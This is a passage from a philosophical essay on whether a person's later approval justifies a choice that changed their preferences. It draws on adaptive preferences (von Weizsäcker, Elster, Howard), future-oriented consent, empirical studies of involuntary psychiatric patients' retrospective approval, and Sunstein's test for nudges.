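In his classroom model, time passes in steps, and a person's preferences at each step are induced by the basket she had at the step before. He illustrates the first definition with somebody who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris. If her preferences are status-quo-favouring, she will still prefer Paris once she has moved there. Ana's preferences also fit the definition, because it allows her to prefer each place while she is in it. The preferences of the woman considering marriage don't fit. In an earlier paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) calls preferences like hers "anti-adaptive" and points out that such a person may see change as an advantage in itself.

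One might expect status-quo-favouring preferences to be enough to rule out circles, since a person who grows attached to each new basket should be hard to lead back to an old one. But Ben's preferences are status-quo-favouring, and he goes round in a circle. von Weizsäcker gives exactly this pattern, with baskets in place of towns, to show that he needs further conditions. For baskets of two goods, he assumes:

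- *Continuity.* If a person prefers y to x, she still does after a small enough change in the baskets or in her preferences.
- *Non-satiation.* She always prefers a basket with more of every good.
- *Regularity.* An indifference curve joins all the baskets that a person finds equally good. If we draw the curves through one basket for two different sets of preferences, they are either the same curve or meet only at that basket.

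His Theorem 1 is that, under these conditions, all improving sequences are non-circular if preferences favour the status quo. The full version of regularity in his appendix adds two technical requirements, one of which is that induced preferences change continuously with the basket. In his book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2024) calls the third condition "single crossing".

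An example with two goods shows how regularity excludes Ben's case. Suppose a tenant who cares only about floor space and free evenings moves to a smaller flat near his office, which gives him more evenings. Once he is used to them, he wants more space than before in return for giving one up. If he then accepts a larger flat further away, it must be good enough that he would have preferred it to his original flat from the start, so he could have skipped the flat near the office. Regularity ensures that he has become more reluctant to make large trades as well as small ones. If his old and new indifference curves could cross twice, he might want more space than before for giving up one evening but less for giving up ten.

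With two goods, any route back to the start has to change direction somewhere, from gaining evenings to gaining space or the other way round. The tenant can skip the flat where the direction changes and still have an improving sequence. If he kept skipping flats this way, he would eventually reduce a circle to two flats, each of which he preferred while living in the other, and the definition of status-quo-favouring preferences rules this out. Ben can't skip any of his towns. He doesn't prefer C to A while he lives in A, so he wouldn't move straight from A to C, and for the same reason he wouldn't move straight from B to A or from C to B. The theorem doesn't apply to him because he has only three separate options, with no indifference curves through them for regularity to restrict.

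For more than two goods, von Weizsäcker adds a condition he calls a triangle inequality. It requires that if x, y and z form an improving sequence, some mixture of x and z could replace y as the middle step. If time passes continuously instead of in steps, the theorem in the 2024 book requires "smoothly" adaptive preferences, a narrower class. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, summarizing von Weizsäcker (2014), states more simply that improvement sequences never circle if and only if preferences are adaptive. Ben's case shows why this simpler version needs the other conditions.

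A shorter proof works if scores can be compared across different preferences. Von Weizsäcker assumes that a person always values a basket most highly once she has got used to it. She moves only if the new basket already looks better than her present one, and getting used to it can't lower its score, so each step of an improving sequence raises the score she gives to what she has. She can therefore never return to the start. Bykvist compares scores in the same way, so under this assumption every step that looks like an improvement beforehand is also one by his standard. Ana's scores satisfy the assumption, because she scores home higher when she lives there and life abroad higher when she lives abroad. Ben's don't, because he gave C a 9 from a distance and a 5 as a resident.

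### What the theorems offer Ana

In the other direction, Theorem 2 assumes continuity, non-satiation and non-circular improving sequences, and that a person with a given budget eventually settles on the same basket whatever her initial preferences. Her preferences are then status-quo-favouring. There is also a ranking of baskets, which numbers V(x) can represent, that stays fixed even if her actual preferences change with every basket. V(y) is greater than V(x) if and only if some improving sequence leads from x to y.

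This suggests a way to break the tie between Ana's options. She would not agree to move abroad all at once, and once abroad she would not agree to move back all at once. But she might gladly spend a month abroad, then a summer, then a year, preferring each step to what she had at the time, until she was living there. If sequences of such improvements never lead back to where they started, no series of steps that she welcomed in the same way could then bring her home. Von Weizsäcker would say that life abroad is, "in a certain sense", superior.

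How much this superiority matters depends on what he calls the *Improvement Axiom*. The axiom applies to people who expect that no improving sequence will return to its start. They prefer such a sequence to keeping what they have, even though they know it will change their preferences. Von Weizsäcker considers this a weak assumption that fits everyday life. It is plausible for rising incomes but less so for changes of character. An idealistic young lawyer might want each of her next five promotions as it comes and still be horrified today by the partner she would become. She could reasonably prefer to stay where she is, even though she would welcome every step.

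The theorems also apply more naturally to shopping than to the large choices that make later approval puzzling. Economists have long found that people who have consumed more of a good tend to want more of it later, as von Weizsäcker's theory predicts. Ana can divide her time between two countries in almost any proportion, but the choice to have a child can't be made in small steps, and a person facing such a choice may be in Ben's position.

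Even for ordinary goods, people with the same budget may settle on different baskets because they started with different preferences. Theorem 2 rules this out by assumption, but von Weizsäcker discusses it separately as a case of path dependence, which can also affect the values of a whole civilisation. A consumer may end up with a basket that she prefers to anything similar, while a very different basket that she has never tried would be even better. She will approve of every step that brought her there.

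## Checking whether the plan produced its own approval

John Rawls imagines two people with different religious or philosophical beliefs, both in full possession of their reason. A psychological process could convert each to the other's view against their wishes, and in time both would sincerely accept their new beliefs. Rawls says we still may not put them through it. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells the case with a psychiatrist deciding whether to use shock therapy to make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. The patient rejects the new belief now but will later endorse both the belief and the treatment.

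The psychiatrist can defend treating his patient by saying that she will be glad he did, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard says this looks like a bad form of bootstrapping, because he has named the cause of her approval without giving any reason for the treatment.

The patient's endorsement is an example of *induced approval*, meaning later approval that exists because the plan changed the judge's preferences. The 9 that Ana would give to life abroad is another example, since she would never score it so highly if she stayed at home. But her 9 seems less suspect than the patient's endorsement.

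### Approval that carries no information

Suppose that when Ana arrives abroad, her employer secretly gives her a drug that makes her give the move a 10 whatever the place is like. She would give the same score to a friendly town with interesting work and to a damp room beside a motorway. She would sincerely rate her life higher than the 6 she would have given it at home.

An outsider who wants to know whether the town suits people like Ana can learn nothing from her 10. Suppose he starts by thinking it equally likely that the town is good or bad for them. Without the drug, Ana would approve of the move with probability 0.9 if the town is good and 0.3 if it is bad. On hearing that she approves, he should raise the probability that the town is good to

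(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

With the drug, she is certain to approve either way, so both 0.9 and 0.3 become 1. The result is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, the same probability he started with before he asked her.

People who think that approval itself makes a plan good would need a different reason to exclude the drugged Ana's 10.

Approval can be informative even when a drug helped to cause it. If Ana is too anxious to leave her flat, medicine for her anxiety may let her meet people and explore the town. She might then score the move 8 if the town is good and 3 if it is bad. Both drugs affect her later score, but after taking the medicine she can still find out that she dislikes the place.

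### Everything we value has a cause

Howard thinks Rawls rejects the psychiatrist's defence too quickly. Our families, bodies and circumstances shape what we value, and nobody objects to education because it influences children's values. A girl who thanks her parents for piano lessons may be judging them by a love of music that the lessons gave her. Howard thinks it matters how the treatment produces the approval. If the treatment simply implants the approval, the approval adds little to the psychiatrist's defence. But the patient's values may develop over time as a result of the treatment, and she may be able to defend them without mentioning the treatment.

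Rawls has an answer to the comparison with education. He allows people to override somebody's wishes for her own good only if her reason or will is evidently failing or absent. They must also act justly, and either follow what they know of her more permanent aims or secure things that anyone would want. A six-year-old's reason is still developing, while the patient's is intact. Rawls can therefore allow piano lessons and forbid the shock therapy, though he adds that education must respect the same limits. His conditions concern what we may do to people. Whether somebody's later approval is good evidence is a separate question, because even if she agreed to a treatment, her later approval may carry no information.

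A person's ability to defend their values is also weaker support than it seems, because a thorough treatment could supply the arguments along with the belief. A clown who is grateful that his father broke his legs to give him a comic walk may argue well for the art of clowning. We would still want to know whether those arguments persuaded him or whether he found them after he already believed in it.

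### Sour grapes

A plan can also win approval by taking away the alternatives. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as his model for *adaptive preferences*, which have shifted unconsciously to fit a reduced set of options. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the shift as a reaction to cognitive dissonance, here the discomfort of wanting something one can't have.

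Suppose a man longs to live abroad, and his government stops issuing passports. A year later he says that foreign cities are filthy and that the ban was wise. The ban itself produced this approval. If he had instead formed his view by spending a month in several foreign cities, he would have learned something.

In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey lists several signs of the change that Elster had in mind. People tend to devalue what they have lost more than they come to value what they still have. They often overshoot, so a man banned from travelling abroad feels disgust at foreign cities when indifference would have been enough to spare him disappointment. The change also reverses quickly. If the government lifts the ban and he is first in the queue for a passport, he probably never stopped wanting to go, because someone who had really learned to dislike foreign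 cities would stay at home.

Breakey separates this from a more sensible response he calls *Hellenistic adaptation*, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person gives up a desire because she can't satisfy it and would be happier without it. The man could say that foreign cities are probably lovely but he has stopped wishing for them, and he would be making no mistake about them.

### Changing one's own character

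Elster accepts that a person can deliberately shape her desires to fit her circumstances and remain autonomous, which roughly means that her desires are her own. He calls this *character planning*. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) identifies three ways Elster tries to distinguish character planning from sour grapes, or adaptive preference formation, and thinks none of them succeeds. Elster describes adaptive preference formation as purely causal, but character planning has causes too. He also stresses that adaptive preference formation is unconscious, but the processes that usually make people hungry or sleepy are unconscious too, and nobody finds them suspect.

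Elster's remaining suggestion is that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas preferences about one's own preferences guide character planning. Colburn replies with Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife who suppresses her wish not to wash the dishes because her upbringing taught her to want only obedient desires. Of the two, her preference about her own desires is the one that looks imposed.

Colburn's own account depends on *covert influence*. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from her. He borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while recognising that he believes it only because they are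 out of reach. A character planner knows what she is doing and why, so the influence on her preferences isn't covert.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues instead that only character planning, not sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The man without a passport may still love crowds, foreign food and foreign languages, which fits badly with despising every foreign city. A careful planner would also have tried to change the tastes that made him want to go. But planning doesn't guarantee autonomy. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, argues that people can compromise their freedom by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression.

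The philosopher Donald Bruckner (2011) argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Somebody who wants ice cream because of a hidden advertisement may enjoy it as much as anyone else. But even if her preference is not defective, the cinema can't cite its sales that evening as proof that its ice cream is good.

### Looking at what people have come to accept

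Other philosophers look less at how a preference arose than at what it leads a person to accept. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, that had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about their condition. Nussbaum judges such contentment against a list of central capabilities, including health and bodily integrity, that she thinks everyone should have. Breakey notes that Nussbaum accepts we are better off for having given up our childhood wish to fly. That preference also adapted to what was possible, but people don't need to fly to live well.

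Anita Superson (2005) argues that giving a woman full information may not remove her *deformed desires*, which oppression produces and which serve other people's interests at her expense. Superson therefore adds a requirement that the woman appreciate her own equal worth, since a woman who did so would find it irrational to adopt such a desire. This standard concerns how the woman regards herself, whereas Nussbaum's concerns what she is able to do and be.

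Bruckner defends many of the people whom these theories criticise. In an article that Breakey discusses, he proposes that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. On this view, it doesn't matter that she didn't choose to acquire the preference, provided she would choose to keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her. We should respect her wish to play, but we don't have to accept her love of tennis as a defence of her parents.

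In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to the assumption that people who accept deprivation lack autonomy or self-respect. A woman who eats after everyone else may know that she is hungry, but depend on her husband's family and think that a quarrel would do her more harm than the hunger. Khader is still suspicious of a preference that conflicts with a standard of basic flourishing if the person formed it in bad conditions and would probably lose it in better ones. Even then, she wants outsiders to talk to the person before they try to change anything.

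Khader's point implies that when such a woman says the arrangement is right for her, she may be accurately reporting on the choices she has. We would be wrong to dismiss her judgement as brainwashing or to treat it as approval of the conditions that left her with those choices.

### Four tests

None of these accounts gives a simple way to check a plan like Ana's. Philosophers have proposed more general tests, and it helps to try each of them on the same three cases. In the first, Ana's employer secretly gives her the drug. In the second, a girl goes through twelve years of ordinary compulsory schooling and is glad of it. In the third, Tom, who despises religion, goes to a church service to please a friend. He keeps going back, argues with the priest for two years, and joins the church.

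| Test | Ana's drug | Schooling | Tom's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the earlier self have accepted the process? | No | Often not | Each visit, perhaps, but not the result |
| Would the approval survive knowing how it arose? | Yes | Usually | Probably |
| Did the change respond to reasons? | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Could the person still have come to disapprove? | No | Yes | Yes |

#### Acceptance by the earlier self

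The earlier self's answer seems right for Ana, who would have refused the drug, and for Rawls's patient, who would refuse the treatment. It seems less reliable for six-year-olds, few of whom would agree to twelve years of school, and for Tom, who would have been appalled to learn where his first visit would lead.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises the underlying problem. Many theories say that a person is autonomous only if she would endorse her preferences on reflection. If she must endorse them before she acquires them, many people who go through a transformative experience won't count as autonomous, because they don't yet endorse what they will come to want. If she must endorse them while she has them, an addict may count as autonomous.

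It seems fairer to require only that the earlier self accept the process. Tom could have agreed to go, listen, argue and leave when he liked, without agreeing to become a believer. This requirement doesn't help the schoolgirl. Accepting the process also doesn't make the later approval informative. If Ana has to go abroad anyway, she might knowingly take the drug so that she will be happy there. Her employer would no longer be deceiving her, but we still couldn't learn anything about the town from her 10.

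#### Approval that survives disclosure

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein study how governments can steer people's choices without removing options. They propose a test they call "as judged by themselves". As Pettigrew explains it, such steering respects a person's autonomy if she is happy with both the influence and the decision once she knows how the influence worked.

Pettigrew illustrates a problem that Paul and Sunstein found with this test. He imagines that he is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and that his government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he agrees. He comes to love the child so much that when the government reveals its methods, he says he is glad it used them. He passes the test, though the methods seem plainly incompatible with his autonomy. The drugged Ana would pass too, because she would thank her employer for the drug.

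Disclosure can also undermine a good judgement. Suppose a doctor learns that she chose medicine because of a television series she watched at twelve. She might be embarrassed and begin to doubt her choice, even though she is good at her work and has since had many reasons to value it.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) proposes a stricter test. A desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and she must be minimally rational and free from self-deception.

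If the drug works by stopping Ana from thinking critically, it fails Christman's test. A more precise drug might leave her reasoning intact and change only how much she loves the place. Ana would have resisted the change beforehand but would not object afterwards, and if the drug works in seconds, she has no time to watch her desire develop. Tom's change took two years, so he had plenty of time to think about it. The girl could do the same as she grew older.

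#### Responsiveness to reasons

A change responds to reasons if the person changes because of something that counts in favour of the plan, and would not have changed without it. The drug fails this test because it would have worked just as well in a dreadful town. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to showing whether approval is evidence of the plan's merits.

Schooling gives a mixed result. The girl may love novels because her teachers helped her notice what is in them, and love her country because she sang its anthem every morning. Tom's case depends on what counts as a reason. He may say he came to recognise the presence of God, while his atheist sister thinks he came to enjoy the music and the company. People who disagree about religion will therefore disagree about whether he passes. Ana's earlier and later selves might disagree in the same way about whether a quiet evening counts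 in favour of a town.

An employer could also satisfy this test while manipulating Ana. He might tell her every good thing about the town and none of the bad, so that she responds to real reasons but only to some of them. The test also seems too strict about love. Pettigrew's adoptive father doesn't love his child for being better than other children, but his love is not a defect, only poor evidence that he was right to adopt, for the reasons Harman gives about the teenage mother.

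#### The possibility of disapproving

The researcher Nora Ammann separates whether a change of values came about legitimately from whether the new values are good. In her example, Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves the music. Elsa comes to love it because she joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Ammann suggests that the difference is how far each person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. She offers this as a starting point, not a complete theory. Someone whose video recommendations gradually fill with jazz is harder to classify.

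Tom does well by this standard if he can leave without losing his job or his family. The schoolgirl can't leave school, but she can come to hate it, as many pupils do. Being free to stop is therefore different from being able to disapprove, and people who want to use her later gratitude as evidence should care more about whether she was able to disapprove.

Ana's approval can be uninformative even if she could have disapproved. If she took a drug that randomly makes half its users love any town and the other half hate it, she would have a 0.5 chance of approving of the move whether the town was good or bad. Her approval therefore wouldn't change the outsider's estimate.

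A right to leave may also be of little use. A cult might let its members leave at any time but gradually remove their wish to do so. In other cases, people can't turn back halfway, but we don't think worse of the change for that reason. A couple who adopt a child can't give themselves a trial year and return her if they dislike what they are becoming, and we would think less of them if they tried.

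### Looking for variation

Even without a perfect test, Ana can learn something useful by asking her employer which cities his staff were living in when they wrote him those grateful letters. If people in pleasant and miserable cities are equally grateful, he may have chosen only the happiest letters or found a way to make everybody grateful, and she can't learn anything about the cities from the letters. If the people in miserable cities complain, the others' gratitude is better evidence about their cities, even if moving abroad has changed what all of them value.

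Her employer's interest in the answer is a reason to check carefully. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) states the philosopher Bernard Williams's principle that people's acceptance of a justification for political power should not be created by the same coercive power it is meant to justify. If we applied this strictly, we might have to disregard approval of the state from almost everyone who went to a state school, since the state taught them much of what they know about it. But citizens' approval of their government is better evidence if their teachers and newspapers could freely criticise it, because the citizens then had a chance to learn what was wrong with it.

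## Acting on others in the expectation of their later approval

Parents who send a child to school and doctors who keep a suicidal patient in hospital have to act before they can get the approval they hope for, and often while the other person is objecting. If they defend their decision by saying that the person will approve later, they are relying on a prediction that the person may not share.

### A bet on the child's later judgement

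The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gave this defence a well-known form in 1983. He thought the moral limit on parents' power over their children depends on what the children will eventually recognise as right, an idea he called *future-oriented consent*. In a passage that Howard quotes, he described parental control as a "wager by parents on children's subsequent recognition of the wisdom of the restrictions".

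Suppose a father stops his daughter from leaving school at fifteen because he expects her to agree with him by thirty, but at thirty she still thinks he was wrong. As Howard reads Dworkin, the father was justified if his expectation was reasonable.

Howard starts from a simple principle and revises it twice. In each version, A makes a decision and B has to live with it.

1. *Predictive Glad.* If A can predict that B will be glad A did something, then doing it is a morally permissible way to treat B.
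2. *Full Predictive Glad.* If A can predict that B will be glad of it, reasonably and with adequate knowledge of her situation, then doing it is a morally permissible way to treat B.
3. *Future Endorsement.* Even if B does not or cannot endorse A's decision now, making it is a morally permissible way to treat B if A can predict that she will reasonably endorse it later.

These principles concern only what A may do to B. Howard gives the example of Madison, whose parents make her take classes for a college entrance exam. If she gets into a good college and is glad she took the classes, she has no complaint. Other people might have one, because she already goes to an expensive private school and her parents could have spent the money more justly.

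The second principle excludes gladness that comes from ignorance or irrationality. The third replaces gladness with endorsement, because people can welcome a result and still condemn the decision behind it. Howard imagines a parent who gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may happily accept the money without thinking the parent was right to gamble. Howard also prefers endorsement to Dworkin's "consent" because philosophers dispute whether anyone can consent to something after it has happened.

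Future Endorsement makes parents think about the child's own future attitudes, which helps when reasonable people disagree about what is good for the child. It also leaves parents some room for other aims. Howard describes a deaf single mother who concludes that her deaf son might benefit most from a cochlear implant. Medical experts advise families to use spoken language with a child who has one, but she has cultural and economic reasons to raise him in sign language. If she refuses the implant, he may one day endorse her decision, even if the implant would have done him more good.

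### The clown whose father broke his legs

Howard tests these principles on the story of a grateful clown whose father broke his legs. The journalist A. J. Liebling published the story in 1962. According to Liebling, an old member of the Fratellini circus family had told it on French television and blessed his father for the comic walk the injury gave him.

In Howard's version, the father reasons that he loves being a clown, that he is glad his own father broke his legs, and that his son will feel the same. The prediction comes true, and the son knows exactly what his father did. If the son's endorsement counts as reasonable, Future Endorsement implies that the father treated him permissibly, which hardly anyone believes.

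According to Howard, the father's mistake was to consider only one future. If he leaves his son's legs alone, the son will be glad of that too, and there will be no reason to distrust his gladness. If he breaks them, the boy will have fewer careers to choose from and may talk himself into liking clowning for that reason, as in Elster's account of sour grapes. The father can see this danger even if he thinks clowning is the best profession, because he can't tell in advance whether his son will love it or merely make the best of it.

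Under Howard's final rule, *Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret*, A is justified in doing something on B's behalf if A can both reasonably predict that B will reasonably be glad of it and reasonably conjecture that B would reasonably have regretted A's not doing it. A and B can be the same person. The table applies the rule to four of Howard's cases, including Milo from the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who longs to be out of school when he is there and to be in school when he is out.

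| Decision | Attitude if it goes ahead | Attitude if it doesn't | What the rule supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman works on her paper | Glad | Regret | Working |
| Milo goes to school | Regret | Regret | Neither option |
| Stevie's mother refuses the implant | Glad | Glad | Neither option |
| The father breaks his son's legs | Glad, but perhaps only making the best of it | Glad | Neither option |

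The last row is awkward because the clown is the example that makes the simpler principles look wrong, yet Howard concedes in a note that her own rule doesn't fit his case, since the father expects no regret on either path. She relies instead on a looser idea, that A may choose an option that will bring reasonable approval over one whose approval may not be reasonable. On this idea, the father may leave the boy's legs alone, and the boy's gratitude couldn't justify breaking them. Whether breaking them is wrong is left open, but the harm to the child seems reason enough to think it is.

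The father's decision will shape the values by which the son judges, so Howard doesn't ask which path would leave the son gladder. Bykvist would compare how the son rated each life while leading it. Without such a comparison, Howard's rule gives no answer when both options are self-endorsing. She accepts this, saying that such options need not be equally good and that parents who face them must keep deliberating on other grounds.

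### Howard's disagreement with Harman

Harman treats future gladness as a good sign unless something defeats it, such as an attachment that the choice itself creates. Howard thinks gladness about one option gives no reason to choose it until we have considered the alternative. She imagines someone who can spend the evening working on a paper or seeing an old friend. Neither would transform him, but he would be glad of either, so his gladness about the paper doesn't show that he should work on it. Harman's Paper Argument, for working on a paper instead of going to a film, seems sound only because we assume Harman would have regretted the film.

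Howard also objects that Harman's defeaters exclude too much. If approval stops counting whenever a decision has shaped the person who approves, parents can't cite their children's later approval to defend piano lessons, camping trips or throwing away a tattered security blanket. Harman is asking what would be best. Howard thinks a changed person's approval can still help to answer her own question, which is what one person may do to another.

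They also disagree about Stevie. Howard doesn't accept that Stevie would be worse off deaf, and thinks his mother may be right to refuse the implant. She adds that his mother can reasonably deny that deaf adults are only making the best of things, because many of their hardships come from how other people treat them.

Harman had considered a rule much like Howard's and rejected it. She thought a reasonable aversion to one path can mislead us just as a reasonable attachment to the other can. The example of the paper and the friend is still a strong case for comparing both futures. But Howard goes too far in saying that gladness about one option is no reason at all. Predicting gladness at least rules out regret, and a parent who is considering five schools and expects the child to regret four of them has learned a lot.

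### The thank-you theory

Psychiatrists have used an argument like Dworkin's to defend treating patients against their will. In 1975 Alan Stone, who taught law and psychiatry at Harvard, proposed what he called the "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment, the legal process for confining someone in a psychiatric hospital. In a review of Stone's book *Mental Health and Law*, Peele (1976) explains the theory as a test of whether a patient who had recovered his reason would thank the people who confined and treated him.

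Another reviewer, Robitscher, quotes a different version of Stone's test, which asks whether a reasonable man with the patient's illness would give up some freedom, in that particular institution, for treatment with a known range of results. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal the patient was not competent to make, and a decent institution that could be expected to treat the patient. On this version, a hospital could be justified in admitting a patient who never thanks anyone. Still, if few patients were thankful, it would be harder to believe that reasonable people would accept the exchange.

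Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, tested how often patients change their minds about whether they needed to be in hospital. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and 270 of them (62 per cent) again after discharge. The interval was four to eight weeks according to the abstract, but two to six according to the methods section. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52 per cent) later said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed it later said they hadn't.

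The figure of 52 per cent overstates the support for the thank-you theory, because many of those 64 patients had entered hospital voluntarily. Among the involuntary patients who had denied needing hospital, 61 per cent still denied it at the second interview. Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds (20 of 45) than those who had not (13 of 18).

Gardner and colleagues found little sign of gratitude, even among patients who had changed their minds. Patients reported as much coercion at the second interview as at the first, and their feelings about the admission had not improved. This makes it less likely that they had come to see the admission as necessary merely because they were in a better mood. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* describes a similar gap in South Africa. At discharge, two thirds of the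 patients recognised that they had needed hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased to have been there.

The review *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young people later appreciate compulsory treatment, particularly if they have good relationships with their carers and clinicians. It adds that doctors don't usually accept later gratitude as a justification for paternalism, though some writers make an exception for anorexia.

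Gardner and colleagues draw on the philosopher Alan Wertheimer to interpret their results. He argued that later approval from a reasonable number of patients may show that doctors were right not to give too much weight to the patients' refusals. The approval doesn't cancel the refusals or replace consent, and the doctors still coerced these patients. On this view, later approval is only evidence about how well the patients were judging when they refused.

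### How many patients approve

The largest study covers 11 European countries. Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients within a week of admission. They later asked them, "Today, do you find it right or wrong that you were admitted to hospital?" Patients answered on a scale from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right), and the researchers counted scores above 5 as approval. Approval was 55 per cent among the 1,809 patients they reached after one month and 63 per cent among the 1,613 they reached after three months.

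The 713 patients missing at three months could change the approval rate considerably. About 1,016 patients approved, so the rate for the original group of 2,326 could be anywhere from 44 per cent, if none of the missing patients approved, to 74 per cent, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, and the patients who dropped out resembled the others in age, diagnosis and the few other characteristics measured. But the researchers had initially interviewed only about half of the eligible patients.

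Not everyone who later approves has changed their mind. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* found that nearly a third of involuntary patients in Norway wanted to be in hospital when researchers asked them after admission. Priebe and colleagues' 63 per cent therefore probably includes people who never objected much, so it doesn't measure how often those who did object came to approve.

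Approval doesn't always grow with time either. In 20 English hospitals that Priebe and colleagues used for comparison, 45 per cent of patients approved after one month and 50 per cent after three. The Norwegian paper cites an English study of 22 hospitals in which only 40 per cent of those interviewed after a year thought their admission justified. Different patients dropped out at each stage, so these figures don't prove that approval fell, but they don't support the idea that patients nearly always approve eventually.

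The rates after three months also differed greatly between countries, ranging from 46 to 86 per cent. After the researchers allowed for differences between patients, views were most favourable in Slovakia and Germany, where the law gave patients the most protection, and least favourable in England, where it gave them the least. Legal protection didn't account for most of the differences, and patients in some countries may simply give higher ratings. But hospitals may also earn more approval by treating people better. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers ten European countries and may include many of the same patients. It found that 57.7 per cent of patients who had received forced medication approved after three months, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others.

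Defenders of the thank-you theory can reply that it was always about patients who have recovered their reason. *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009) supports this reply. Most patients who regained the capacity to make treatment decisions approved of their treatment, even if doctors had overridden their wishes, and they were more likely to approve than patients who had not regained it. This comparison would be weaker evidence if assessors took a patient's continued insistence that she had never been ill as a sign that she still lacked capacity, because patients who disapproved of their treatment would then be less likely to be counted as having regained it.

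The answers also depend on what patients think the alternative was. In interviews by Katsakou and her colleagues, patients who thought their admission was wrong believed less coercive help would have been enough. Even patients with mixed views, who agreed that they had needed urgent treatment, thought community care or a shorter voluntary stay might have worked. A patient may therefore say that going to hospital was right, meaning it was better than no help at all, and still think her doctors should have tried something else first.

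Howard's rule also requires a comparison with similar people whose refusals the doctors respected. Neither Gardner and colleagues nor Priebe and colleagues followed such people, so their figures cover only one of the two futures. Some of those people might have been glad they stayed at home, others might have wished somebody had stopped them, and some might have died. A doctor applying the rule also has to predict what a particular patient will think, and a prediction based on a rate of 63 per cent in a large group is little better than a guess.

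### Approval that depends on how things turned out

Doctors also treat people who are too ill to agree or refuse. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports on patients who had surgery for bleeding in the brain. All 27 patients who could answer for themselves approved of the operation afterwards. Relatives answered for another 31 and approved in 25 cases. The patients who could answer had probably recovered better than the rest, so their unanimous approval is weaker evidence in favor of the operation than it seems.

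Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, studied 704 patients from an intensive care unit for brain and nerve disorders. Retrospective consent varied with how well patients had recovered, and 91 per cent of those who had regained their independence a year later gave it. As with Howard's slot machine, if a doctor treats two patients with the same prospects and only one recovers, he made equally good decisions for both, though only one may thank him. To find out whether patients endorse his decisions, researchers would have to ask them whether treatment was right given what he knew at the time.

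### Nudges and the people who come to like them

Governments also influence people in the hope that those people will later approve of the result. Thaler and Sunstein call such measures *nudges* if they leave people free to choose otherwise, as reminders, warnings and default options do. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) considers whether this means people's judgement before or after the nudge, and distinguishes three kinds of case.

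In the first, the nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already have. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Edna has been meaning to join her university's pension plan for years and is pleased when the university enrols her automatically. Sunstein compares such nudges to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would, though she still chooses the destination.

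The second kind involves self-control. Ted smokes and wishes he could stop. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets upset him so much that he quits, and he is glad. Like Luke and Edna, he approves both before and after, so it doesn't matter which judgement the test refers to.

In the third kind, people would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge creates the preference by which they judge it. Mary's health insurer enrols her in its Bronze plan, which is cheap but covers less, and she prefers it. If the insurer had enrolled her in the expensive Gold plan, she would have preferred that. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. He will agree if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuse if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it.

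Mary is in much the same position as Ana, because both of her options are self-endorsing. Sunstein accepts that the test can't be used to choose between her two plans. He would ask directly which plan is better for her welfare, or look at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He still thinks the test is useful because it rules out some nudges, such as putting the salads at the front of a cafeteria if the customers dislike what they end up eating.

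### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden thinks that the test works for people like Ted but that few people admit to a problem like his. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some self-control problem, but he had first told them that many people believe they have one. Someone can also admit to eating too much without wanting the government to help her stop.

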